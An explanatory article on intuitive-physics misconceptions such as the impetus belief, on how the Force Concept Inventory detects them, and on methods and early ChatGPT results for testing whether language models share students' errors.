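# Do Language Models Share Human Misconceptions About Physics and Everyday Science?

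## What do people get wrong about the physical world?

Intuitive physics is the understanding of motion, force, heat and other physical phenomena that people have without formal instruction. Much of it serves them well, letting them catch balls, stack dishes and pour drinks without calculating anything. But it also includes misconceptions, which are false beliefs about how the world works that many people hold and that turn up across situations. Psychologists and physics teachers began to document these in earnest in the late 1970s and built tests to detect them. After chatbots came into wide use, researchers gave the same tests to language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict which words come next. Those collections contain both physics textbooks and the everyday talk of people who hold the misconceptions, so a model might learn the correct physics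 or the misconceptions.

The best-studied misconceptions concern motion and force. Others, about heat, chemistry, living things and the sky, have a literature of their own.

### Four mistaken beliefs about motion

Many people hold the impetus belief, which is that pushing an object puts a force into it that keeps it moving until the force gradually runs out. They would say that a curling stone slides across the ice after release because it still carries force from the hand. In Newtonian mechanics there is no such force. Forces change an object's velocity, and steady motion in a straight line needs no force. The push ends when the hand lets go, and from then on the only horizontal force on the stone is friction, which acts backwards and slows it. On perfectly smooth ice, with no air in the way, the stone would keep its speed and direction indefinitely.

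The name comes from medieval physics. Jean Buridan, a 14th-century philosopher, held that a thrower gives a stone an impetus, which air resistance and weight wear down until the stone drops. Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *Common sense concepts about motion*, found much the same belief among modern students. They tested 478 university physics students and interviewed 22 people who had taken the test. When asked what kept an object moving, the students spoke of "the force of velocity" or said that the object had "still got some force inside". Most of them could recite Newton's laws on request but could not see how the laws applied to the question. Vicovaro (2023), in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, notes that the belief works reasonably well as a rule of thumb in a world full of friction.

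People also misjudge what happens when something in motion drops its load. A woman walks at 1.5 metres per second and lets a ball fall from a height of 1.2 metres. Many people expect the ball to land directly below the point where she released it. But the ball was moving forward with her hand, and nothing takes that motion away when she opens her fingers. Without air resistance, its position after a time *t* is

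x = vt, y = h − ½gt²

where *v* is her walking speed, *h* the height of her hand and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The fall takes about half a second, in which the ball travels some 75 centimetres forward, and if she keeps walking it lands directly below her hand. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, asked children about a ball that rolls off a table and about the same ball falling from a moving model train. The youngest thought that it would fall straight down in both cases. One of Halloun and Hestenes's students offered a reason for treating carried objects differently. A hand that throws a ball gives it power to go straight, he argued, whereas an aeroplane was "just carrying it".

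A third belief is that an object forced along a curved path will keep curving once it is free. When a ball rolls out of a spiral tube lying flat on a table, many people draw its path continuing to curve. One student told Halloun and Hestenes that an object will go on doing what it "was trained to do". In Newtonian mechanics, the ball travels in a straight line in the direction it was heading at the exit, because the wall of the tube is no longer pushing it sideways.

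People also misjudge the forces in collisions. When a bowling ball strikes a pin, most people would say that the ball exerts the larger force, because it is heavier and more active. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal in size and opposite in direction. Their effects differ because acceleration is force divided by mass, so a pin with a quarter of the ball's mass undergoes four times the acceleration. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) called this misconception the dominance principle. In their analysis, students picture an interaction as a struggle that the stronger side wins. They counted the misconception among the last that students give up, and found it in three of 16 physics graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed.

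### How McCloskey and his colleagues tested for impetus

Michael McCloskey, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, helped make these errors famous. He and his colleagues Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green published the tube problem in 1980. *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor article on their study, emphasized that many students still seemed to hold the medieval idea after completing one or more physics courses, a result that startled teachers.

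In 1981 the same three researchers showed people drawings of a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw the path the ball would take if someone cut the cord at various points of the swing. At the top of the swing the ball is momentarily at rest, so it would drop straight down, but about a third of the participants drew it flying off on a curve. At the lowest point it is moving horizontally and would follow a parabola. According to Smith, Battaglia and Vul, who repeated the task in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, only 11% of the 1981 participants drew impetus paths, in which the ball follows its old arc for a while and then falls. So even in one of the founding experiments of the impetus theory, few people made the error it is named after, though errors in general were common.

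Performance on the tube problem also varies with age, but it does not improve steadily. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the problem to college students and to children between 4 and 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse. If that pattern is right, children seem to acquire the belief in curved motion rather than start out with it, and some later lose it.

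### Naive theories or loose pieces?

Psychologists broadly agree on what the errors are but disagree about what causes them. One view is that people hold naive theories, which are sets of connected false beliefs that lead to the same kind of wrong prediction in different situations. McCloskey (1983) concluded in *Naive Theories of Motion* that people acquire very well developed theories of this sort through experience, and that these theories resemble a pre-Newtonian theory of physics. Stella Vosniadou, a developmental psychologist, holds the related view that children form a framework of assumptions from early experience and fit what they learn at school into it.

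Andrea diSessa, a researcher in science education, argues that people rely on many small intuitions about the physical world rather than a theory. Examples are that more effort brings more result and that motion dies away. People draw these intuitions from ordinary events, and each is often right. In his account, they make mistakes when the features of a problem prompt an intuition that doesn't fit it. A problem with the same physics but different features may prompt another intuition and lead them to the correct answer.

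Halloun and Hestenes's survey supports both views. Before the course, 65% of the students gave predominantly impetus answers, 18% Aristotelian and 17% Newtonian. The interviews also suggest that these beliefs were more than passing impressions, because students repeated their earlier answers and defended them against demonstrations. One student watched a ball leave a rotating arm on a parabola and maintained that it had first continued in a circle, too briefly to see. But nearly every student mixed ideas from all three systems, and students did not apply most of the beliefs consistently from one question to the next. The table gives the share of students who showed a belief at least once and the share who kept to it across similar questions.

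| Belief | Before the course: at least once | Before: consistently | After the course: at least once | After: consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object slows down when no net force acts on it | 47% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| A constant force gives a constant speed | 66% | 2% | 54% | 1% |
| An object needs an impetus to keep moving | 65% | 40% | 44% | 24% |
| The path of an object depends on the impetus it received | 37% | 3% | 15% | 1% |

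Halloun and Hestenes described what they found as bundles of loosely related and sometimes inconsistent concepts. Three of the four rows support this description. The third row does not, because well over half of the students who ever appealed to an impetus did so throughout, and a defender of naive theories can fairly cite that result.

Consistency scores are also hard to interpret, because a low score can mean that someone has no theory or that he has one whose distinctions the scorer does not recognise. One student in the survey predicted three different paths for a ball with the same starting speed, depending on whether a hand had thrown it, an aeroplane had released it or it had left the edge of a table. A physicist would mark him as inconsistent for giving different answers to the same problem, but the student thought that how the ball got its speed mattered.

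For *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) asked 80 college students to draw the path of a ball leaving a clear plastic spiral tube mounted on a board. They also asked about water from a hose running through the same tube, and half of the students got the water question first. The physics is the same in both cases, but 53 students drew a straight path for the water and only 31 did for the ball. If people applied a general principle that curved paths persist, they should have drawn the water curving too.

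Solving the water problem first didn't help much with the ball problem either. Among the students who got the water problem right, 15 of the 26 who saw it first also got the ball problem right, compared with 10 of the 27 who saw the ball problem first. The difference suggests some transfer, but with groups of this size it could easily be chance. A second experiment with 81 women added a rifle with a curved barrel as another familiar case and again found no transfer. Asked for their reasons, one participant said that bullets always go straight, as does water from even a twisted hose, but that the ball would follow the curve of the tube. Others said that liquids do not pick up curvature as solids do.

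Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander took a position between the two camps. They concluded that people first look for a remembered experience that matches the problem, and fall back on general beliefs about motion, including impetus, only when they find none. *Are Conceptions Of Motion Based On A Naive Theory Or On Prototypes?* offers similar evidence from interviews, in which people solving motion problems felt that they were acting out the scene in their minds rather than deducing an answer from a theory. Vicovaro describes another example, in which people understood the balance of a lever, which they know from seesaws, but failed on the balance of hydraulic pressures, although the underlying law has the same form.

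This evidence favors the fragment view for most misconceptions. The impetus belief is a partial exception because it is more stable than the others and more likely to appear where people have no relevant experience. Anyone testing whether a language model has a naive theory will also have to work out whether its answers follow from one principle or are separate from each other.

### The same person, a different task

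People's answers also depend on how a researcher asks. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* that adults who watch a ball leave the curved tube pick out the natural path better than adults who see only still pictures.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul took this further by testing 32 undergraduates in three ways on how a pendulum's ball flies after a knife cuts its cord. In the catching task, the students moved a bucket to where they expected the ball to land. In the releasing task, the bucket was fixed and they chose when to cut the cord. The screen hid the ball's flight so that they couldn't learn by watching it. Afterwards, they drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum, as in the 1981 experiment.

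The researchers compared each student's catches and releases with five models. One applied Newton's equations of motion, with some added uncertainty about the scene and the ball's path. The other four used mistaken rules, including impetus. The Newtonian model was the best fit for 24 of the 32 students, but only 7 of the 32 drew roughly Newtonian paths. A mistaken rule was the best fit for the other eight students, but none of them drew paths that followed the rule that fit their catches and releases, and no student drew an impetus path.

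A second experiment tested whether the drawings were worse because they started from a still picture. Another 67 students drew the path on a screen, about half of them after watching the pendulum swing. Seeing the motion did not improve the drawings overall, and it made them worse for the top of the swing, where 6% of the students who had seen it drew the correct vertical drop, compared with 24% of those who had not. The students who had seen the motion apparently thought the ball still had some sideways speed.

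Smith and colleagues infer that people draw on two kinds of knowledge. One resembles a simulation, uses precise quantities and guides action. The other consists of pieces that can be put into words, much like those diSessa describes, and people use it to explain and sketch. They acknowledge that a drawing might instead be just a noisy reading of the same accurate simulation, but they consider this less likely because people make similar errors in spoken explanations without having drawn anything. The experiment is limited because the drawing task always came last and each student made only four drawings, compared with hundreds of catches and releases.

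The errors persist in many of the realistic tasks that Vicovaro's review covers. In collisions, for instance, people attend to the force that the moving object exerts and overlook the force that the struck object exerts back. Using lifelike animated spheres reduces this bias but does not remove it. Written tests measure only what people can express or recognise in words, which is also all that a language model working from text has to go on.

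### How a concept inventory turns misconceptions into a test

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of understanding whose wrong options, called distractors, match known misconceptions. To find these misconceptions, researchers collect students' answers and interview them about their reasons until the same mistaken ideas keep coming up. They then write those ideas into the distractors in everyday language. A student's choice of distractor therefore indicates what the student may believe, whereas a wrong choice on an ordinary exam, where distractors may be little more than filler, shows only that the student did not know the answer.

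The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) is the best-known test of this kind. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published it in 1992 and took about half of its questions from the diagnostic test that Halloun and Hestenes had used. The familiar version has 30 questions about simple situations in which objects fall, fly, collide or push on one another, and none requires a calculation. *Evaluating Concept Learning*, a set of physics teaching slides from the University of Maryland, calls the wrong answer choices "malicious" because they come from research on students' most common responses. Hestenes and colleagues listed 28 misconceptions behind these choices, in six groups that correspond roughly to six parts of the Newtonian concept of force. Five of these are variants of the impetus misconception that differ in how an object gains and loses impetus.

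"Force Concept Inventory" reported that physics professors tend to find the test's questions trivial until they see how their own students do. Each question has five options, so guessing would yield about 20%. Students in regular physics classes at Arizona high schools averaged 27% before instruction and 48% after it. Students in a regular introductory course at Harvard averaged 77% after instruction.

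Hestenes and colleagues made strong claims about what such a score shows. They regarded the FCI as a probe of belief systems and said explicitly that it was not a test of intelligence. They gave single answers little weight, because students without Newtonian ideas sometimes choose the right option and students with them sometimes make mistakes, but they held that only "a true Newtonian" consistently chooses correctly. They set the threshold for Newtonian thinking at a score of about 80%. They also held that teachers can learn more from errors than from correct answers.

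To check this, Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students about their choices. Most had firm reasons, and he found their explanations very predictable from earlier interviews. Students who understood a Newtonian concept rarely chose an answer that contradicted it, but students fairly often chose the Newtonian answer for non-Newtonian reasons. The authors concluded that the score is an upper bound on understanding, except perhaps above 80%. They acknowledged that two questions were weak because students could reach the correct answer through the dominance principle or a belief in fading impetus. Another problem was that ten of the 16 graduate students Hestenes interviewed had moderate to severe trouble reading English text, often because they skipped small words such as prepositions. The authors dropped two questions that most people misread.

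The method depends on test-takers not having seen the answers. Hestenes and colleagues wrote that students can memorise the FCI like anything else, and that correct answers mean little without the reasoning the questions should prompt. Teachers therefore keep the questions out of circulation, and PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)* page, where instructors obtain the test, restricts downloads to high-school and college faculty. According to the 1992 paper, teachers can spot a leaked test or a class drilled for it because the answers cluster unnaturally, most noticeably when every student picks the same wrong one.

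## How would one recognise a naive theory in a language model?

When a student picks the impetus option on the FCI, teachers can draw on decades of interviews to judge what the student probably thinks. They have no such record for a language model. A model might choose the same option by luck, because the wording resembles sentences in its training text, or because it applies an impetus rule wherever something moves. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to ask the same question repeatedly, record which distractor the model chooses each time, and ask other questions about the same physics. Repeating a question is easier with a model than with a student, who would remember it, because each new conversation with a model can start with no memory of earlier ones.

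### Four patterns of error

Someone with the impetus belief would get the following three questions wrong. The Newtonian answers given here ignore the effects of air. Which horizontal forces act on a curling stone after release? The Newtonian answer is friction alone, while the impetus answer is that the hand's force still pushes the stone forward. Which forces act on a ball thrown straight up, while it is still rising? The Newtonian answer is gravity alone, while the impetus answer is that the hand's force still pushes the ball up. What happens to the speed of a puck sliding over perfectly smooth ice? The Newtonian answer is that it doesn't change, while the impetus answer is that the puck gradually slows down.

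A model that has no settled answer will pick different distractors in different runs. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the term "confabulation" for such answers, which are both wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about a drug's molecular target sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper distinguishes confabulations from consistent errors that a model learns from common misconceptions in its training data.

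A model might instead make unrelated human errors. Its answers might include the common student claim that the hand's force still pushes the rising ball, but also the claim that the puck keeps its speed. Most of the students in Halloun and Hestenes's survey had a similar mix of ideas, so such a model would resemble people without having a theory.

A model with a naive theory would give the impetus answer to all three questions and to a fourth in a setting nobody had tried before. It would also answer correctly wherever impetus theory and Newtonian mechanics agree. For example, a stone released from rest falls straight down under both theories.

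Finally, a model can give the same wrong answer run after run, even though few students would choose it.

| Pattern | Repeated answers to one question | Choice of distractor | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Change from run to run | Little or no preference | Errors fall at random |
| Unconnected human errors | Steady, or split roughly as people split | Popular with students | No single rule accounts for the errors |
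| Naive theory | Steady, as long as the model keeps to the theory | The option that expresses the false rule | The same false rule accounts for the errors |
| Errors peculiar to the model | Steady | Often unpopular with students | Errors go with a shared word, picture or type of problem |

The rows can overlap. For instance, a model could have a connected false theory that no human holds, which would combine the last two.

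### Imitation, misreading and the wrong template

If people often write that a thrown ball carries the force of the throw, a language model learns to give that sentence a high probability, whether or not it is true. Errors that come from imitation should therefore match the wrong answers that students choose most often. Across many runs, the model's answers might also split in roughly the same proportions as the training text. Whether its errors on related questions were consistent with each other would depend on whether the errors of the people who wrote the text were. Since the evidence on people mostly favors fragmented ideas over a coherent theory, imitation should usually produce unconnected human errors, with belief in impetus the most likely exception.

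A model can also apply physics correctly but still answer wrongly because it misread the question. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests of three chatbots on the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI), which has 21 questions on reference frames and relative motion. The English translation of one question used the word "comoving", which has a specialised sense in relativity that the Italian original lacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered it wrongly in 97% of runs, although 87% of students got it right. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the wrong answers fell to 20%. The first result alone would have looked like a very stable error about motion, but a single word caused most of the wrong answers.

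A model can misread a picture in the same way. In another CRCI question, a drone flies across a river while a boat passes, and GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in all 30 runs because it misread the drone's direction. The physics it then applied was correct for the scene it had described. Tufino and colleagues could tell because they had each model describe the picture, reason about the physics and then answer, and they coded the three steps separately. They note that this coding classifies what the model wrote and does not reveal its internal process. If misreading is the cause, the errors should be stable and peculiar to the model, and they should disappear when a researcher rewrites the misread word or describes the picture in text.

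The remaining explanation is that the model applies the wrong textbook template. Physics textbooks repeat a small stock of situations, such as blocks on slopes and boats on rivers, with a standard solution for each. A model that has learned thousands of these solutions might apply one to a question that only looks similar. Students do this too. *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II* (2016) describes how students see friction in a problem, recall the formula for maximum static friction, and use it where it does not apply. The closest example in the CRCI results may be a handful of runs in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro misread the picture of the drone and also assumed that boats in physics problems are generally slower than drones.

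Template errors should be consistent and depend on a question's surface features rather than its physics. If a mention of friction triggers the error, the model should make it in unrelated problems that mention friction, but not when the same problem is posed without the word. The choice of distractor is less informative here, because students who use the same formula may choose the same option.

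### Why a false theory might be cheap to learn

A program that predicts a text well can also store it compactly, because it has to record only the places where its predictions fail. So training a language model to predict better is closely related to compressing its training text. This is some reason to expect a model to learn a coherent false theory more easily than a list of unrelated errors.

Suppose a text contains 5,000 algebra problems, each with a wrong answer drawn from twelve possible ones. If the errors are random, recording them takes about 3.6 bits per problem, or about 18,000 bits in total, and memorising one error does not help the model predict the next. But if every error comes from the false rule that *a(b + c)* equals *ab + c*, the model needs to store only that one short rule, however many problems there are. It can also answer new problems in the same wrong way. The correct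 rule, *ab + ac*, takes about as much space to store, so the compression argument gives no reason to expect a model to learn a true theory rather than an equally simple false one.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models that he trained from scratch. In his main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59% in the largest of the four main models, which had 86 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). When the errors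 followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Later runs with models of up to about 3 billion parameters gave roughly 53 to 57% for random errors and 50% for coherent ones.

When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models usually preferred the false solution. They did so in 72% of comparisons when the ratio was 60 to 40, and in 90% when it was 80 to 20. A model could therefore learn a widespread and consistent misconception, though in these experiments the models preferred a false rule only when it appeared more often than the correct one.

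Krestnikov has weaker evidence that compression is the cause. If it were, false rules that take more storage should lose more probability to the truth, but increasing the number of constants in a rule from one to 64 did not have this effect. One simple false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution, did lose some probability to the truth, and he has no explanation for it. He treats compression as the motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism he has measured, and makes no claims about commercial models. The work is also a single-author preprint on synthetic mathematics, which is far from everyday talk about balls and pucks.

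Another of his experiments bears on the dispute between naive theories and fragments. The text contained ten different errors, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which appeared. Models with at least 418 million parameters could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to about 44%. Krestnikov cannot say whether the models' predictions had shifted towards the false answers or had just become less certain of the right one, and the correct solution still received more probability than the error matching the digit. But in diSessa's account too, features of the problem determine which intuition comes to mind. If those features are regular enough, a text predictor can also learn the fragments and their cues easily. The argument from ease of learning therefore counts against arbitrary errors but does little to show that a model will have a theory instead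 of well-cued fragments.

### Does the model choose the students' wrong answer?

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, introduced a measure of how closely a model's wrong answers match those of students. For each question that the model gets wrong, the alignment score is

alignment score = share of students who chose the model's wrong answer ÷ share who chose the most popular wrong answer

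and the researchers average it over all the model's errors. In their example, 30% of students choose distractor B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. A model that wrongly chooses B scores 1. One that chooses C scores 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, which sounds like a fair match. But a model that picked one of the three distractors by rolling a die would score 1, 0.67 or 0.50 with equal probability, and its average would be

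(1 + 0.67 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.72

So the model that chose C did slightly worse than chance. A score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance, which Liu and colleagues do not report for the scores of about 0.65 to 0.80 that they measured.

The floor also varies by question. If students spread evenly over three distractors, every choice scores 1 and the question can't show whether the model errs like a student. If 60% of them choose one distractor, 3% another and 2% the last, the floor drops to 0.36, and a high score would be much better evidence that it does. An average score over many questions has to be compared with the average floor for the same questions.

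Researchers who compare human and machine vision have dealt with a similar problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for the overlap in errors that would occur by chance, using a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected from two independent test-takers. Two people who each get 80% of the questions right will agree on 68% of them by chance, since both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. An agreement of 68% therefore gives a kappa of zero. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models and humans, well short of the maximum of 1. The same correction changes the example's alignment score from 0.67 to −0.2, which is below chance.

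Even a score far above the floor would not show that a model holds a naive theory. The measure scores each question separately, so a model that makes unrelated human errors can score as high as one whose errors all follow from a single false rule.

### How steady are the answers?

Response entropy measures how widely a set of answers spreads over the options. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to option *i*, then

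H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the options that received any answers. Thirty identical answers give 0 bits, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answers to a question with four options split 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%, the terms are 0.44, 0.46, 0.37 and 0.29, and the entropy is about 1.57 bits. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, when each gets a quarter of the answers.

In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) apply the formula to the wrong answers alone and convert the result into an effective number of distractors, 2 to the power H. If the 60% option in the example above is correct, the wrong answers split 50/30/20, which gives about 2.8 effective distractors out of three. They tried the method on two groups of physics students in Botswana who had taken a 47-question test on force and motion.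 On the seven poorly answered questions with the most concentrated errors, 55% to 89% of the wrong answers were ones that earlier research had linked to a misconception.

Concentration is therefore a decent sign of a misconception in a class but a weaker one in a model, as the "comoving" question shows. A wide spread of answers does not prove guessing either. Diener and colleagues note that several equally attractive distractors can produce the same pattern.

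The entropy of a class also measures something different from the entropy of a model. A class has high entropy when its students disagree with one another, even if each student would give the same answer every time. Thirty runs of one model are more like thirty interviews with one person. The model's entropy depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At the lowest temperature, a model that was nearly undecided between two options could give the same one every time.

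It is less clear what a model believes when its answers vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But a model that used Newtonian mechanics in some conversations and an impetus theory in others would look just as unstable on a single question. Unlike a model that was guessing, it would give consistent answers to different questions within a conversation.

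### Do the errors hang together?

Suppose a model gets each of the three questions about the stone, the ball and the puck wrong 40% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all three wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If a single false rule causes the errors, it will get all three wrong close to 40% of the time, because it gets them all wrong when it applies the rule and all right when it doesn't. The average number of errors is 1.2 in both cases, and only their distribution differs.

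| Wrong answers out of three | Independent errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 60% |
| One | 43.2% | 0% |
| Two | 28.8% | 0% |
| Three | 6.4% | 40% |

The test works only if the questions share whatever leads the model to apply the rule. If a researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, and the model applies the impetus rule at random in 40% of conversations, the errors are independent and the rate of triple errors is again 6.4%. Asking all three in one conversation avoids this, but the model may then keep its later answers consistent with its first. One solution is to write many versions of the set, in different styles and settings, and still ask each question separately. If the model's use of the rule depends on the style or setting, the errors will cluster in some versions and be absent from others.

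Errors can also cluster because some versions are harder or contain the same confusing word, so it helps to check which distractors the model chose. Suppose each question has four distractors, only one of which expresses the impetus belief, and the model answers each question wrongly 40% of the time. If its errors are independent and spread evenly, it will choose the impetus option on any one question 10% of the time, and on all three 0.1% of the time. Even if 70% of its errors went to the impetus option, as they might in a model that imitated students, it would make all three impetus errors only about 2% of the time. If it made all three nearly 40% of the time, that would be hard to explain without a common rule. If a model makes the same errors in every run and every version, these probabilities can't be calculated, and the evidence has to come from new situations in which the rule predicts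 a particular wrong answer in advance.

This approach draws heavily on research on students. In *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish take sets of questions that an expert would solve with the same idea and record which idea a student uses on each. A student who uses one idea throughout is in a pure state. A student who uses the correct idea on three questions and a false one on two is in a mixed state, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Answers that fit no known idea go into a separate category. Bao and Redish regard the mixture as a property of the student's thinking rather than noise around a single underlying belief.

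They also sort answers by the idea behind them rather than by letter. In one FCI question, three of the distractors include a force in the direction of motion. If a model spread its answers evenly over those three, their entropy would be 1.58 bits, which looks like scatter, but every answer would express the same misconception.

Bao and Redish warn that the measured state depends on the choice of questions as well as on the student. They cite a study in which engineering students compared the upward and downward forces on objects moving vertically at constant velocity. 90% correctly said that the forces were equal for a metal sphere on a platform moving smoothly down, but only 54% did for an elevator on a cable, and 36% said that the cable pulled harder than gravity. A test with only elevator questions would have made the false belief look much more consistent than it was. The same could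 happen with a language model if all three questions came from similar settings.

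## What did the first chatbots get wrong on the Force Concept Inventory?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months physics teachers were giving it the FCI. It first ran on GPT-3.5, and from March 2023 paying users could also choose its successor, GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the early studies are still useful because their authors disagreed about whether the errors resembled students' and published enough of the answers for others to check.

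### Three tests of ChatGPT

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT the assessments from a university course. He concluded that it would narrowly pass while showing many of a beginner's preconceptions. In the preprint's single run of the FCI, GPT-3.5 answered 18 of the 30 questions correctly. The test's developers regard that score, 60%, as the point where students have barely begun to use Newtonian ideas coherently.

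West (2023) ran a similar test in *AI and the FCI* without knowing of Kortemeyer's. He left out seven questions that relied on pictures because he thought describing the pictures in words would change the questions too much. GPT-3.5 got 15 of the other 23 right, and GPT-4 got 22. In a follow-up, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023), he included all 30 questions, and GPT-3.5 got 15 right and GPT-4 got 28.

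West also had the models answer the same questions up to ten more times and reworded some of them, for instance by replacing a boy throwing a steel ball with a girl tossing a rock. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied considerably between repeats. Rewording mostly changed answers that had already been wrong. GPT-4's answers, including its two wrong ones, hardly changed.

In *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt gave the FCI to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT five times, asking all the questions in one conversation each time. In one further run they used a separate conversation for each question, and in two others they assigned the chatbot a role. They also gave it a chemistry inventory. ChatGPT averaged 51% on the FCI, but its scores varied widely by topic.

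| Part of the force concept | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's third law (forces between two objects) | 4 | 88% |
| Newton's first law (motion without a net force) | 8 | 63% |
| Superposition (how forces combine) | 4 | 63% |
| Types of force | 12 | 50% |
| Kinematics (speed, direction and path) | 7 | 23% |
| Newton's second law (force and acceleration) | 4 | 19% |

ChatGPT did no better than chance on kinematics and the second law. Some questions count towards more than one topic. The averages appear to cover all eight runs, since 28 correct answers out of 32 would give the 88% average for the third law.

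### Student errors or nonsense?

The three studies roughly agree on how often GPT-3.5 was wrong, but they disagree on what its errors were like. Kortemeyer read several of the wrong answers as signs of the impetus belief. Wheeler and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT had many of the same misconceptions as students, and the conference version, *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* (Wheeler and Scherr, 2023), repeats this conclusion. But West read GPT-3.5's explanations for its 15 wrong answers, almost all of which struck him as random or self-contradictory, whereas a student who is wrong often reasons logically from a false premise.

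West's main example is a question about a steel ball swung in a horizontal circle on a string. The string breaks, and students choose the ball's path as seen from above. In his version, the ball is moving north when the string breaks, so the correct answer is that it continues north in a straight line.

GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the ball would move in a straight line along the tangent to the circle. It then wrote that the ball's tangential velocity pointed east because the ball was moving north. It added that gravity would pull the ball down, so the ball would curve to the west. It chose the option in which the ball starts out north and curves west.

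A student who chose this option might well believe that circular motion continues after release, as many people believe of a ball leaving a curved tube. But GPT-3.5 had stated the opposite principle in its first sentence. West suggests that the word "tangential" is common in texts about released balls, but that no compass direction should be more common than another. A model trained on these texts could therefore state the right principle and then pick a direction more or less at random.

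Wheeler and colleagues quote another answer to the same question, in which ChatGPT also started with the straight tangent. It then added that the person holding the string was also moving in a circle, so the ball would curve inwards towards the person. Apart from their correct beginning, the two explanations have almost nothing in common, yet both end with a curved path. GPT-3.5 may have favoured that path and produced an arbitrary reason for it. But two answers are not much evidence, and two random choices among the four wrong options would agree a quarter of the time.

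In West's own results, some of the wrong choices also appear not to have been random. GPT-3.5 got 15 of the 30 questions wrong, but only about ten of its answers varied much when he repeated the questions, so at least five or so of the wrong answers must have been fairly steady. An incoherent explanation is good evidence that a model is not reasoning from a theory, but a model that gives one can still consistently prefer a particular wrong answer.

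### A rocket in orbit and a kicked puck

Two other questions produced errors with more of a pattern. In one, a rocket drifts through deep space until its engine starts to push it at right angles to its original motion. The push keeps pointing in the same direction, so the rocket keeps its original speed in one direction and gains speed in the other. If it was drifting at 30 metres per second and the engine has added 40 at right angles, its speed is

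√(30² + 40²) = 50 metres per second

and it continues to rise while the engine is on. The path is a parabola.

In Wheeler and colleagues' test, ChatGPT answered that the rocket would move in a circle at constant speed. That would be correct if the push turned with the rocket and stayed at right angles to its motion, as gravity does for a satellite in a circular orbit. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT treated the question as a familiar one about orbits. In West's test, GPT-3.5 also described a circular path, but with increasing speed, so it chose the right option. West doubted that many first-year students imagine a rocket moving in a circle, even though 57% of his own students got the question wrong after a semester of physics.

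In the other question, a hockey puck slides over a frictionless surface and receives a quick kick at right angles to its path. It should move off diagonally in a straight line. In one answer that Wheeler and colleagues quote, ChatGPT treated the kick as a lasting force that made the puck follow a curve at constant speed. So in three answers from two studies, GPT-3.5 turned a push at right angles into something like circular motion. It seems to have applied the wrong textbook template, since textbooks explain circular motion with a force perpendicular to the motion.

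A different answer about the puck is much closer to what a student might give. When asked for the puck's speed just after the kick, ChatGPT added the puck's earlier speed to the speed from the kick. If those speeds were 3 and 4 metres per second, this would give 7, but the correct answer is 5 because the two motions are at right angles. Adding speeds as if direction did not matter is one of the misconceptions that the FCI was designed to detect. The comparison with students works much less well for ChatGPT's answer about the circling rocket.

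### Do the answer letters point to impetus?

Kortemeyer's evidence for the impetus misconception consists mainly of four wrong answers, all from the same run. The FCI's developers published a table that pairs each distractor with a misconception. The version for the current 30-question test classifies the four answers as follows.

| Question | What GPT-3.5 chose | Misconception in the FCI's table |
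|---|---|---|
| 8: path of the puck after the kick | Straight in the direction of the kick | The last force to act determines motion |
| 9: speed of the puck after the kick | The speed from the kick alone | The last force to act determines motion |
| 21: path of the rocket while the engine is on | Straight in the direction of the push | The last force to act determines motion |
| 23: path of the rocket after the engine stops | Straight in its original direction | An object loses or recovers its original impetus |

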